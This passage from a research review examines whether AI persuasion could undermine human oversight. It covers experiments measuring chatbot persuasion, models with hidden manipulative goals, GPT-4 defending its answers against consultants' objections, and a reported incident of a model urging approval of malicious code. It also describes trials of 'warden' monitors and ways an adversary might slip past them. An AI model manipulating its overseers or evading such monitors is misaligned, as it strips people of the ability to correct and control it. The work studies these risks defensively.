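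Shah agreed that such cases were plausible and worth attention, but thought it more important to get AI systems to try to do what people want. Dai asked for ballpark figures. Shah offered some "very fake numbers", and warned beforehand that if they favoured persuasion he would distrust the numbers and keep his opinion. He estimated that:

- alignment failure was 100 times as likely as persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, if nobody worked specifically on preventing it;
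- a piece of alignment work done now was 10 times as likely to target the right problem;
- a piece of alignment work was also 10 times as hard to produce.

The last two cancel out, so Shah valued effort on alignment about 100 times as highly. Dai found the first ratio "really extreme" and put it at between 1 and 5. Dai pointed out that if alignment failure had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Shah's ratio would mean persuasion had a 0.1% chance. Shah said that was about right. On the same assumption, Dai's ratio would mean persuasion had a 2% to 10% chance.

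### What Shah's probability measures

Shah was estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe that would not have happened in an otherwise identical world where people had solved AI persuasion. He chose this definition because it measures how much good solving the problem would do.

The definition leaves out every catastrophe that something else would have caused anyway. If persuasion ruined 50 out of 1,000 possible futures, but war or misaligned AI would have ruined 49 of those regardless, Shah's figure would be 1 in 1,000. So someone could accept his figure and still expect persuasion to do enormous damage.

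Risks defined this way can overlap, because some catastrophes happen only if two things go wrong. Suppose a misaligned AI system causes a disaster only because it talks its overseers out of shutting it down. Solving either alignment or persuasion would have prevented the disaster, so it counts towards both risks. Shah was therefore wrong to believe that the risks were mutually exclusive and that their probabilities could not add up to more than 100%. The table gives an invented example in which 100 out of 1,000 futures end in catastrophe.

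| Cause of the catastrophe | Futures | Would solving alignment prevent it? | Would solving persuasion prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI that can succeed without persuading anyone | 75 | Yes | No |
| Misaligned AI that succeeds only by persuading its overseers | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion between people whose AI systems are aligned | 1 | No | Yes |
| Several failures at once, each sufficient | 4 | No | No |

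Solving alignment prevents 95 of these catastrophes and solving persuasion prevents 21, a ratio of about 4.5, within Dai's range. But if the second row counts only as alignment failure, solving persuasion prevents just one, and the ratio is 95, close to Shah's. A disagreement as large as theirs could therefore come entirely from how people classify the second row. Shah and Dai did not discuss that row, although it matters most for oversight.

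*Risks from AI persuasion*, a post from late 2021 that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, does mention the overlap between persuasion and alignment. It estimates that persuasion, as a separate problem, is maybe 10 times smaller than alignment, but that persuasion across society might play a significant part in a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failures. A defence against persuasion wouldn't necessarily prevent that quarter, because persuasion could play a part in a catastrophe without being essential to it.

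### Shah's reasons for a low number

Shah considered the danger speculative because it requires three things to happen. First, people have to choose to use AI for persuasion rather than, say, retire in luxury to small communities of their own. Second, AI has to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, or people have to neglect the defence. Third, the results have to be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. However, a danger that requires three steps is not necessarily remote. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8. At 10% each, it would be 1 in 1,000.

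The first step is much easier when the targets are a few overseers, because it takes only one developer that badly wants its model approved, or the model itself acting to get approved. The last step is also shorter, because the overseers may be deciding whether to stop a dangerous system. The middle step could be easier or harder. A government can protect twenty officials far better than it can protect the public, but an attacker can also study them far more closely. The threat to overseers also depends on the system really being dangerous, but that is mostly the alignment problem, which Shah already took seriously.

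Shah's second reason was that many other risks were comparable to persuasion. He guessed that if he talked to lots of people about their worries as much as he had talked to Dai and others about this one, he would end up with 10 to 300 other risks of similar size and plausibility. If the risks are mutually exclusive, each can have a probability of at most about 1/10 to 1/300, depending on how many there are. The 1/10 limit is as high as Dai's highest figure, so the argument counts against Dai only if the list is long. Shah expected the true probabilities to be well below the limit, since reaching it would make catastrophe certain. His figure of 1 in 1,000 is what each risk would get if a 10% chance of catastrophe were split equally among 100 risks.

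When overseers can be swayed, though, other risks get worse too. The same official may have to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether its developer can keep thieves from copying it. Protecting that official from persuasion therefore reduces both dangers.

Shah's third reason was that a society that failed to deal with persuasion would probably fail at other problems too. If he learned that a catastrophe had happened and that persuasion had been a big problem, he would conclude that society had been very bad at coordinating. Other problems would then probably have caused a catastrophe even if somebody had solved persuasion. Alignment seemed to him more of a direct technical challenge, so failing at it would be weaker evidence of general incompetence.

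Dai also thought society was bad at coordinating, but saw this as a reason to worry. When Shah suggested that laws and norms could handle some of Dai's cases, Dai brought up COVID-19. Governments could have stockpiled reusable respirators and mailed them to everyone at very low cost compared with the damage the pandemic did, but had not.

Shah's inference is weaker if persuasion is one of the *causes* of bad coordination, because solving the persuasion problem would then also help society deal with its other problems. It is also weaker when only a few people have to be fooled. A country could have good courts, honest scientists and a competent civil service, and still lose control of an AI system because three people believed a false safety report. Their mistake would be evidence that the country had let too much depend on them, but little evidence about the rest of the country.

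Shah ended by broadly agreeing with Dai's points and said the difference mostly came down to the numbers they would assign.

### Letters that could have argued the opposite

Shah and Dai also argued over what an assistant could do about a suspicious letter. Shah hoped the assistant could tell when someone had optimised a philosophical argument for persuasion, or could at least present the counterarguments just as persuasively. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to tell the difference, since correct philosophy can also be very persuasive. Dai added that if assistants answered every argument with persuasive counterarguments, friends might be afraid to send each other any, in case the assistant talked the recipient into the opposite view.

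Shah then imagined what he would do as the assistant. He might not know that anyone had designed the letter to persuade, but he could know of persuasive counterarguments that it left out and suggest that the reader look at them. Or he could tell the reader that they might have received other letters that would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one.

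The second warning has the advantage that the reader doesn't have to read counterarguments. It applies Armstrong's any-belief condition to a single reader and topic. If a suitably written letter could convince this reader of either conclusion, being convinced by a letter is not evidence that its conclusion is correct.

Dai objected that bad counterarguments can persuade people too. The assistant would always find persuasive arguments on the other side, so it would always report that the letter looked one-sided. Reading these counterarguments would not be safe, and a reader who wasn't very cautious might read them anyway and be persuaded by them instead.

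A warning that appears on every letter doesn't help the reader decide which letters to trust. A more useful warning would report how many attempts the assistant needed to find a convincing letter. If it needed ten for one conclusion and ten thousand for the opposite, that would be some evidence for the first, as long as true conclusions are generally easier to argue for. They probably are when the reader can check the facts, since a false account of a safety test has to match the records. This is much less clear when the question is how much risk the public should accept.

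Private readers can also leave a letter unopened and remain undecided, but an overseer who learns that the right letter could convince them either way must still approve or reject the system.

Shah conceded that if the letter also persuaded the assistant, and the assistant had no counterarguments, "you're hosed", but he saw no reason to expect this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast of how advanced AI might develop, had given a possible reason a year earlier in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He suggested that anyone who steals a copy of an AI system can experiment on it until they find something that persuades it, which they can't do with a person. If so, an AI guard is no more reliable than the security that keeps attackers from copying it.

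### How strong a persuader has to be

Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that AI-powered memetic warfare would make all humans "effectively insane", one of the AI disaster scenarios Dai had listed. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that people would get worse at working out the truth together, but not massively worse. He still thought this mattered, because a society that is worse at solving problems in general is also worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. He thought it would be almost as bad if the decline happened only within the AI safety community or the groups it was trying to influence. Many overseers of AI belong to one or the other.

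Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were more important than alignment. If we hold the importance of alignment fixed, that chance alone makes persuasion at least a twentieth as important on average, which is five times Shah's ratio.

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes levels of ability well short of persuading anyone of anything. After talking to a "highly competent" persuader, about half of people trust it above other sources for the next few days, even though they have been told that it may lie and fake its evidence. A "moderately competent" assistant gives people correct answers to everyday questions that they can check, and about half come to trust it on questions they can't check and let it filter what they read. The post estimates a 15% chance that the first will become possible at least a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance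 that the second will. The second is more worrying for oversight because the AI can gain people's trust without winning any arguments.

Cody Rushing makes a similar case in the post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the source of the story about the politician and the adviser. Rushing answers three objections.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them. Rushing points out that many political staffers already use AI to summarise bills, and that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This is good evidence that AI systems can reach officials, but not that they can sway them.

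Another objection is that people are stubborn about things they have an incentive not to believe. Rushing replies that officials will have a strong general incentive to trust an AI that is usually right. In the story, the politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Officials who distrust their AI will also work more slowly than rivals who don't. Rushing's reply seems plausible, especially for busy people, though an overseer whose whole job is to find faults has more reason to check.

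The last objection is that other people or AI systems will expose the lies. Rushing answers that the AI may decide which messages the official sees, and that rival AIs might collude with it or never get the chance to catch it. The post cites as a historical parallel how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. But those executives had a large financial stake in that belief, so the example shows that people resist unwelcome truths and is weaker evidence about a regulator who would be blamed for a disaster.

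A commenter who disagreed with Rushing compared AI systems to human technical advisers. The commenter argued that advisers often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and that politicians trust them too much or too little, yet this has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected AI persuasion to be similar, unless decision makers could no longer understand events and had to defer to their advisers on almost everything. Rushing replied that human advisers had been less dangerous because the people they advised still did most of the important thinking. Rushing added that AI might not even need to be "that good" at persuasion, since much of its influence would come from earned trust and control over information. The commenter accepted much of this but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem, which was the temptation to defer to AI on every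 strategic question because it was so competent.

What the danger is called affects how to defend against it. A guard that screens messages for manipulation can help an overseer who is being manipulated. It does much less for one who has stopped forming independent judgments and may defer to the guard as well. Oversight could then still be hollow even if premise 2 were false and no AI could persuade anyone of anything.

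*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that modestly superhuman persuasion is enough if the AI chooses its targets well. A friend of the author had objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which societies notice new tricks and push back. The post replies that some humans have taken over countries, so an AI could back several promising people and put more effort into those who made progress. The first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect good things from AI and are biased in favour of what they helped to build.

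The historical argument is fairly weak. Even by the post's own account, most people who want that much power fail, and an AI that backed many of them would also have many chances to be caught. The point about targets is stronger. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of winning over each of five company heads, it would have a 41% chance of winning over at least one. Whether one is enough depends on what that person can do alone.

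### Whether AI will become that persuasive

In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz could not understand why anyone would expect advanced AI to remain relatively unpersuasive. He argued that it could combine the skills of many human persuaders, think much faster, and notice every small reaction. If people responded better to a human, it could tell one what to say through an earpiece.

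Some of the disagreement is about what "superpersuasion" means. One commenter believed for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, imagining an ordinary conversation after which the listener magically agrees. They changed their mind when a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception count too. These dangers are familiar to overseers, and institutions already have rules against bribing and threatening officials. An overseer would probably also find a threat easier to spot than a selective argument.

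Another commenter was more sceptical, seeing no progress towards superpersuasion since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, despite impressive progress in other areas. The commenter argued that developers could not train models to be more persuasive because they had no scalable way to measure how persuasive a response was, and that many people had learned to recognise AI writing and ignore it.

The sceptic's claim is about the trend in AI's persuasive ability, so it is compatible with that ability already being high. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI systems reliably out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. The sceptic's claim is less convincing about training. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they could report their opinions. The post admits that this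 signal is imperfect, because it is short-term and people don't always believe what they say they believe.

Oversight provides a more direct signal of persuasion. Developers already train models on human ratings, and a rater who approves a wrong answer has, in effect, been persuaded by it. According to the post, it is much easier to ask people whether an explanation convinced them than to find an expert who can check it. Developers routinely measure whether an AI has convinced a reviewer that its work is sound, even if nobody can measure whether it has permanently changed someone's politics.

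## How persuasive AI has been with the public and with professionals checking its work

Premise 2 of the argument is that some AI systems can move an overseer's judgment to any conclusion. Researchers have measured how far AI systems move people's opinions in more than 100,000 conversations. Nearly all of these were with paid members of the public, and most were about politics. There is much less evidence about professionals checking an AI system's work.

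### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model, and rated it again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and told each model which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

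People who talked with a model moved an average of 9.4 points further towards its side than a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points. In the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

Tailoring the message to each listener, a common worry about AI persuasion, added only about 0.4 points. The researchers tried this in several ways, for example by giving models a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training.

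Models also moved people more when told to focus on facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when told simply to be as persuasive as they could (8.3 points). Telling them to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train an AI to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Christiano had imagined much the same attack. The method increased persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. One model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So both developers and people with far less money can measure persuasion on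 a large scale and select for it.

More persuasive models were generally less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

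Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on a 100-point scale on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Someone who began at 20 would end up at about 46, still slightly opposed.

The study had no human persuaders for comparison. It also measured only stated opinions, and participants had little to lose by changing theirs.

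### AI against champion debaters

Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

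AI moved people about 13 points. The table shows how the human persuaders did. The best performers in every group except the first could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
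| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. So if superhuman persuasion means being more persuasive than the best humans, AI has probably achieved it in short text conversations between strangers.

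The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. The elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This illustrates Armstrong's point that an AI's power depends on the terms of contact.

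The number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that a claim was true, which supports the reasoning behind premise 4. However, the shifts in their views are far too small to meet the any-belief condition.

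Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fading of persuasion's effects matters less when a decision takes effect immediately. If an overseer is persuaded to approve the release of a model's weights, doubts that return months later don't help much.

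In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

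Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants had chosen to take part and did not know their persuaders. Experienced negotiators or trusted friends might be more persuasive than the humans in the study. The experiments also provide little evidence about spoken or in-person persuasion.

### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

Both of those studies measured all persuasion, including persuasion by good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* looked specifically at manipulation. It had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

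Both versions of the AI had the same kind of hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other had instructions not to deceive anyone.

The results are odds ratios rather than average shifts, so they are hard to compare with the points above. AI's advantage over the cards was greatest in finance, where it changed how people divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one and made them more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice. On public policy, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on donations. On health, the manipulative version got more people to switch supplements, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards.

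In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have turned to such appeals when it was already failing to persuade.

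A guard that works by spotting manipulative techniques could therefore catch most of the threats and guilt trips and still do little to reduce the AI's influence, especially if that influence comes from many ordinary-looking claims.

The researchers measured beliefs and actions straight after the conversation and then told participants about the deception, so the study can't show whether the effects would have lasted. They also deliberately kept the stakes low. They did not let participants leave the browser window, in case they discovered that the charities in the policy task were invented, whereas an overseer can usually look things up. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these findings to a small group of engineers or regulators.

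### Outside the survey

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive effects are not visible in elections or public debate, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. If AI were very persuasive, those effects ought to be visible.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, is also sceptical, with a best guess that AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. This is consistent with the experiments because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. For example, a model can beat a debating champion in a 14-minute text conversation and still be worse than a good salesperson at keeping a client for ten years.

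Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, offers a more specific explanation for the gap. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

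Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users to have conversations like that.

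Voters can refuse to discuss tax policy with a chatbot, but overseers often can't avoid hearing the case for the system they are checking. So Kalla's larger figure may better indicate how exposed an overseer is, though the smaller one is the better guide for the public.

The covert result is also less reassuring for overseers than for voters. Ordinary chatbot users may discuss an economic policy only occasionally. But if an engineer uses an AI assistant all day to review the safety of other AI systems, the assistant could influence the engineer's view of that subject in almost every exchange.

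### Consultants who pushed back

Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues from Harvard and the University of Warwick carried out the most relevant study of professionals, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied what happened when 72 consultants tried to check the model's answers.

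GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation rather than reconsider it, and it did so harder the more the consultants pushed. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first supplied more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but didn't change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider range of tactics and began to sound like a salesperson.

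Nobody seems to have told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants, unlike the models in the experiments with the public. The consultants were asking for reasons and pointing out inconsistencies, as an overseer should. If questioning a system leads it to argue harder, a conscientious overseer may face more persuasion than a lazy one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the consultants hadn't requested much of the data GPT-4 gave them, and that it could overwhelm them. In the debating experiments, the AI's advantage similarly came from the volume of its claims.

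The study is much weaker evidence about how often such tactics succeed. What matters most for oversight is the share of *correct* objections that the AI talked people out of, and Walsh's account describes what GPT-4 wrote but doesn't include that figure. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, said that people might be persuaded or might be worn down until they accepted the answer. Both would be failures of oversight, but only the first is persuasion, and an overseer who was only worn down may still object after resting.

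The number of participants also differs between accounts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. The figure of 72 may cover only those who tried to check the model's work.

Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable recommendation, as a student might defend an essay to a professor. Downes also thinks language models were simply imitating how people respond when someone asks them to validate an answer. This is a good objection to calling the behaviour manipulation, but a weaker one to the worry about oversight, because an overseer who asks a system to check itself needs it to look for mistakes, regardless of why it fails to.

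A more serious problem is that the model, GPT-4, came out in 2023, and developers have changed how they train models several times since. The experiments with newer models described above involved the public, not professionals checking the model's own answers, so they don't show whether the behaviour has persisted. A repeat with current models should use questions with known answers and record how often people abandon a correct objection.

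In one real case in July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### From thirteen points to any belief

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from total opposition to total support while the other 87 didn't move. The first pattern might not change any decisions, but the second would be alarming if an attacker could tell in advance which 13 people to approach.

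The share of opponents who change their minds is closer to what matters for oversight. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Suppose these figures applied to the invented overseer from earlier, who stops 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If an AI reversed 48% of the correct stops, the overseer would approve 53% of bad plans, and a good plan would be only 1.7 times as likely as a bad one to be approved. With the human persuaders, that ratio would be between 2.2 and 2.8. An institution that required a ratio of at least 2 could tolerate the human persuaders but not the AI.

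That calculation probably overstates the danger. Some participants would have crossed the midpoint anyway, because people don't always give the same answer, and many may have had only a mild opinion about the policy. Even at 48%, about half of the opponents were not persuaded, so the evidence is far from supporting premise 2 in its extreme form.

The any-belief condition also concerns whether the same system can argue people into a claim or its opposite. Costello and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. As the title indicates, AI could convince people that the theories were true. In an earlier experiment described by Linch, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief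 in conspiracies by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

So AI can push people both towards and away from false beliefs. But the people in the 2026 experiment started out uncertain. An overseer who has read a log showing that a system copied itself to another server knows that it did, but may be uncertain whether it did so by accident.

Changing an opinion is also easier than changing an important decision. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations could also affect political behaviour, such as signing petitions. However, an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and the information-heavy approach that works well on opinions worked less well on actions. The charity experiment involved real money, but at most £1. Linch thinks that donations this small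 may not be a good guide to larger ones. An official who could lose their job over a bad approval has a much stronger reason to resist persuasion.

It is unclear how much being an overseer protects someone from persuasion. Overseers usually know that they are dealing with an AI, but that knowledge may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion with an AI, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed the AI was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people thought there was little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because it either couldn't really hold an opinion or had a fixed one.

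This effect may be weaker for overseers than for people chatting about exercise, because an overseer's job is to argue back. But it suggests that a label saying "this message is from an AI" is a weak warning. Overseers need to know that the system may have a stake in the answer.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In the 2026 debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. The difference is small, but few members of the public know as much about housing policy as a good engineer knows about the system they work on.

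Accountability could help more, because it gives people a reason to check. Participants lost nothing by believing a false statistic. None of these experiments tested whether people with time, access to the evidence and a personal stake in getting the answer right would have changed their views as much.

### What the experiments may understate

Most of the experiments involve a single conversation, whereas an overseer may work with the same assistant for years. Rushing's argument about earned trust depends on this difference. Kalla's eight-week study comes closest to testing a long relationship, and its result counts against the idea that small covert nudges quickly add up. But it tested covert arguments on only one topic, and it didn't measure how much people would defer to an assistant that gave them one piece of bad advice after eight weeks of excellent advice.

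Nearly all the experiments also test one AI talking to one person. An overseer might instead get the same claim from an assistant, an automated report and a colleague who had asked a chatbot. If one model had produced all three, the overseer would have only one source, though it would look like three. The politician in Rushing's story faced this sort of campaign, and we can't judge how well it would work from studies of single conversations.

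Ethics rules limit what researchers can try, but Linch points to a rare comparison, based on a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, and they ranked it at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the same model on the forum itself, its accounts lied about who they were and reached the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The experiment caused a scandal. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap may not be entirely due to the lying. The gap also seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that inventing facts didn't make a model more persuasive. Perhaps lying about identity helps more than inventing facts because it gives people a reason to trust everything else the persuader says.

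The models in the experiments are also no longer the strongest. If the 2025 relationship between scale and persuasion held, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power would move people about 5 points further in a nine-minute conversation. Better training methods could add more, as the two versions of GPT-4o suggest. Neither gain would bring AI close to persuading anyone of anything in nine minutes, but an AI trying to influence its overseer would usually have longer.

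## Trials of AI helpers for people facing an AI persuader

In the persuasion experiments with the public, participants faced the AI alone. Researchers have since tried giving people a second AI to help them, and these trials are the closest they have come to testing a safeguard against AI persuasion.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, ran the most direct trial. Their "warden" is a language model that follows a conversation between a person and another AI and privately advises the person. The other AI, the adversary, has a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker of two candidates. After each of the adversary's messages, the warden either sends the person a short note or stays silent. It doesn't see the adversary's private reasoning and can't block or rewrite its messages, and the person makes the decision.

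The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods and recruited 120 people online. Some participants had a warden throughout and the others never did. Everyone made four decisions, each after a conversation of 9 to 11 turns. In two of the four conversations, an honest AI replaced the adversary. This kept participants from assuming that every AI was trying to manipulate them and let the researchers measure the harm done by false alarms.

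The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. This mismatch makes the test more realistic, because people may one day need to use a trusted but weaker AI to monitor an untrusted, stronger one.

The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The table shows how the warden did in each of the four decisions.

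| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Often mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Users often offered narrower access instead |
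| Which strategy to pitch to a board | The riskier one | 38 points | Users chose the better strategy more often |
| Which fund to invest in | One with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Pushed some users towards avoiding the worst outcome, at the expense of average returns |

Each drop in the table is based on only about 60 decisions, roughly half of them made with a warden, so the differences between rows may be partly due to chance. The adversary also didn't cause all of the remaining 30.4%, since some people would have chosen badly without any encouragement.

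### The price of false alarms

When the AI persuader was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. The warden sometimes turned people against good advice.

Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common adversaries are. It prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with adversaries and causes 8.6 per 100 conversations with honest AIs. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are with adversaries. If falling for an adversary is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, that threshold drops to 2.4%.

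Overseers may not belong in the second group, even though approving a dangerous system is usually much worse than delaying a safe one, because some of the good advice they receive is warnings. If a guard persuades a safety team that an honest colleague's warning is an attempt to manipulate them, the guard's false alarm could do as much harm as a successful attack.

The same figures can be applied to the invented overseer who, left alone, stops 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If an adversary reversed 65.4% of the correct stops, a good plan would be only 1.3 times as likely as a bad one to win approval. With a warden, the adversary would reverse 30.4% of them, while false alarms would cut approvals of good plans from 90% to 81.4%. The ratio would then be 2.2. That is a large improvement, and enough for an institution that needs good plans to be twice as likely to pass, but it is a long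 way below the ratio of 9 that the overseer achieved when nobody was interfering. (The calculation treats every success as a reversed judgment, which overstates the adversary's power.)

### How good a warden has to be

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. These covered 14 decisions, two of them about oversight. In one, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model with three unresolved problems. In the other, an AI confined to a secure environment asks its operator for unrestricted internet access.

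In the 9,408 conversations used to measure its overall effect, the warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also cut good decisions with honest AIs by 14.8 percentage points, a higher rate of false alarms than in the human study.

The researchers then varied the warden's ability. The adversary was always the strongest of three models from one developer, and the person's stand-in was always the weakest. A warden as weak as the stand-in held the adversary to 13.5%, 21.2 points lower than with no warden. A mid-strength warden held it to 12.8%, and a warden as strong as the adversary held it to 10.8%.

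A much weaker warden did nearly as well as an equal one, which is better than the parity claim would lead one to expect. A warden no cleverer than the person it protects can still help, because it only has to watch for manipulation while the person is busy with the decision. Telling the stand-in to be suspicious, with no warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

Strong wardens may also have done only slightly better than weak ones because these decisions were easy to check. In the investment task, participants could see each fund's fees and odds, so a warden could simply tell them to go back to the numbers. An overseer judging an AI system's research may have no such numbers for a weak warden to point to.

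The simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare wardens rather than to estimate how easily people can be manipulated.

Even the human study differs from the case that worries Christiano and Dai. Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model, not a superhuman persuader in the extreme sense. The conversations were short, and participants had little to lose. The adversary also wasn't instructed to get past the warden. A real attacker might study the warden and write messages that it would let through, or that would persuade it as well.

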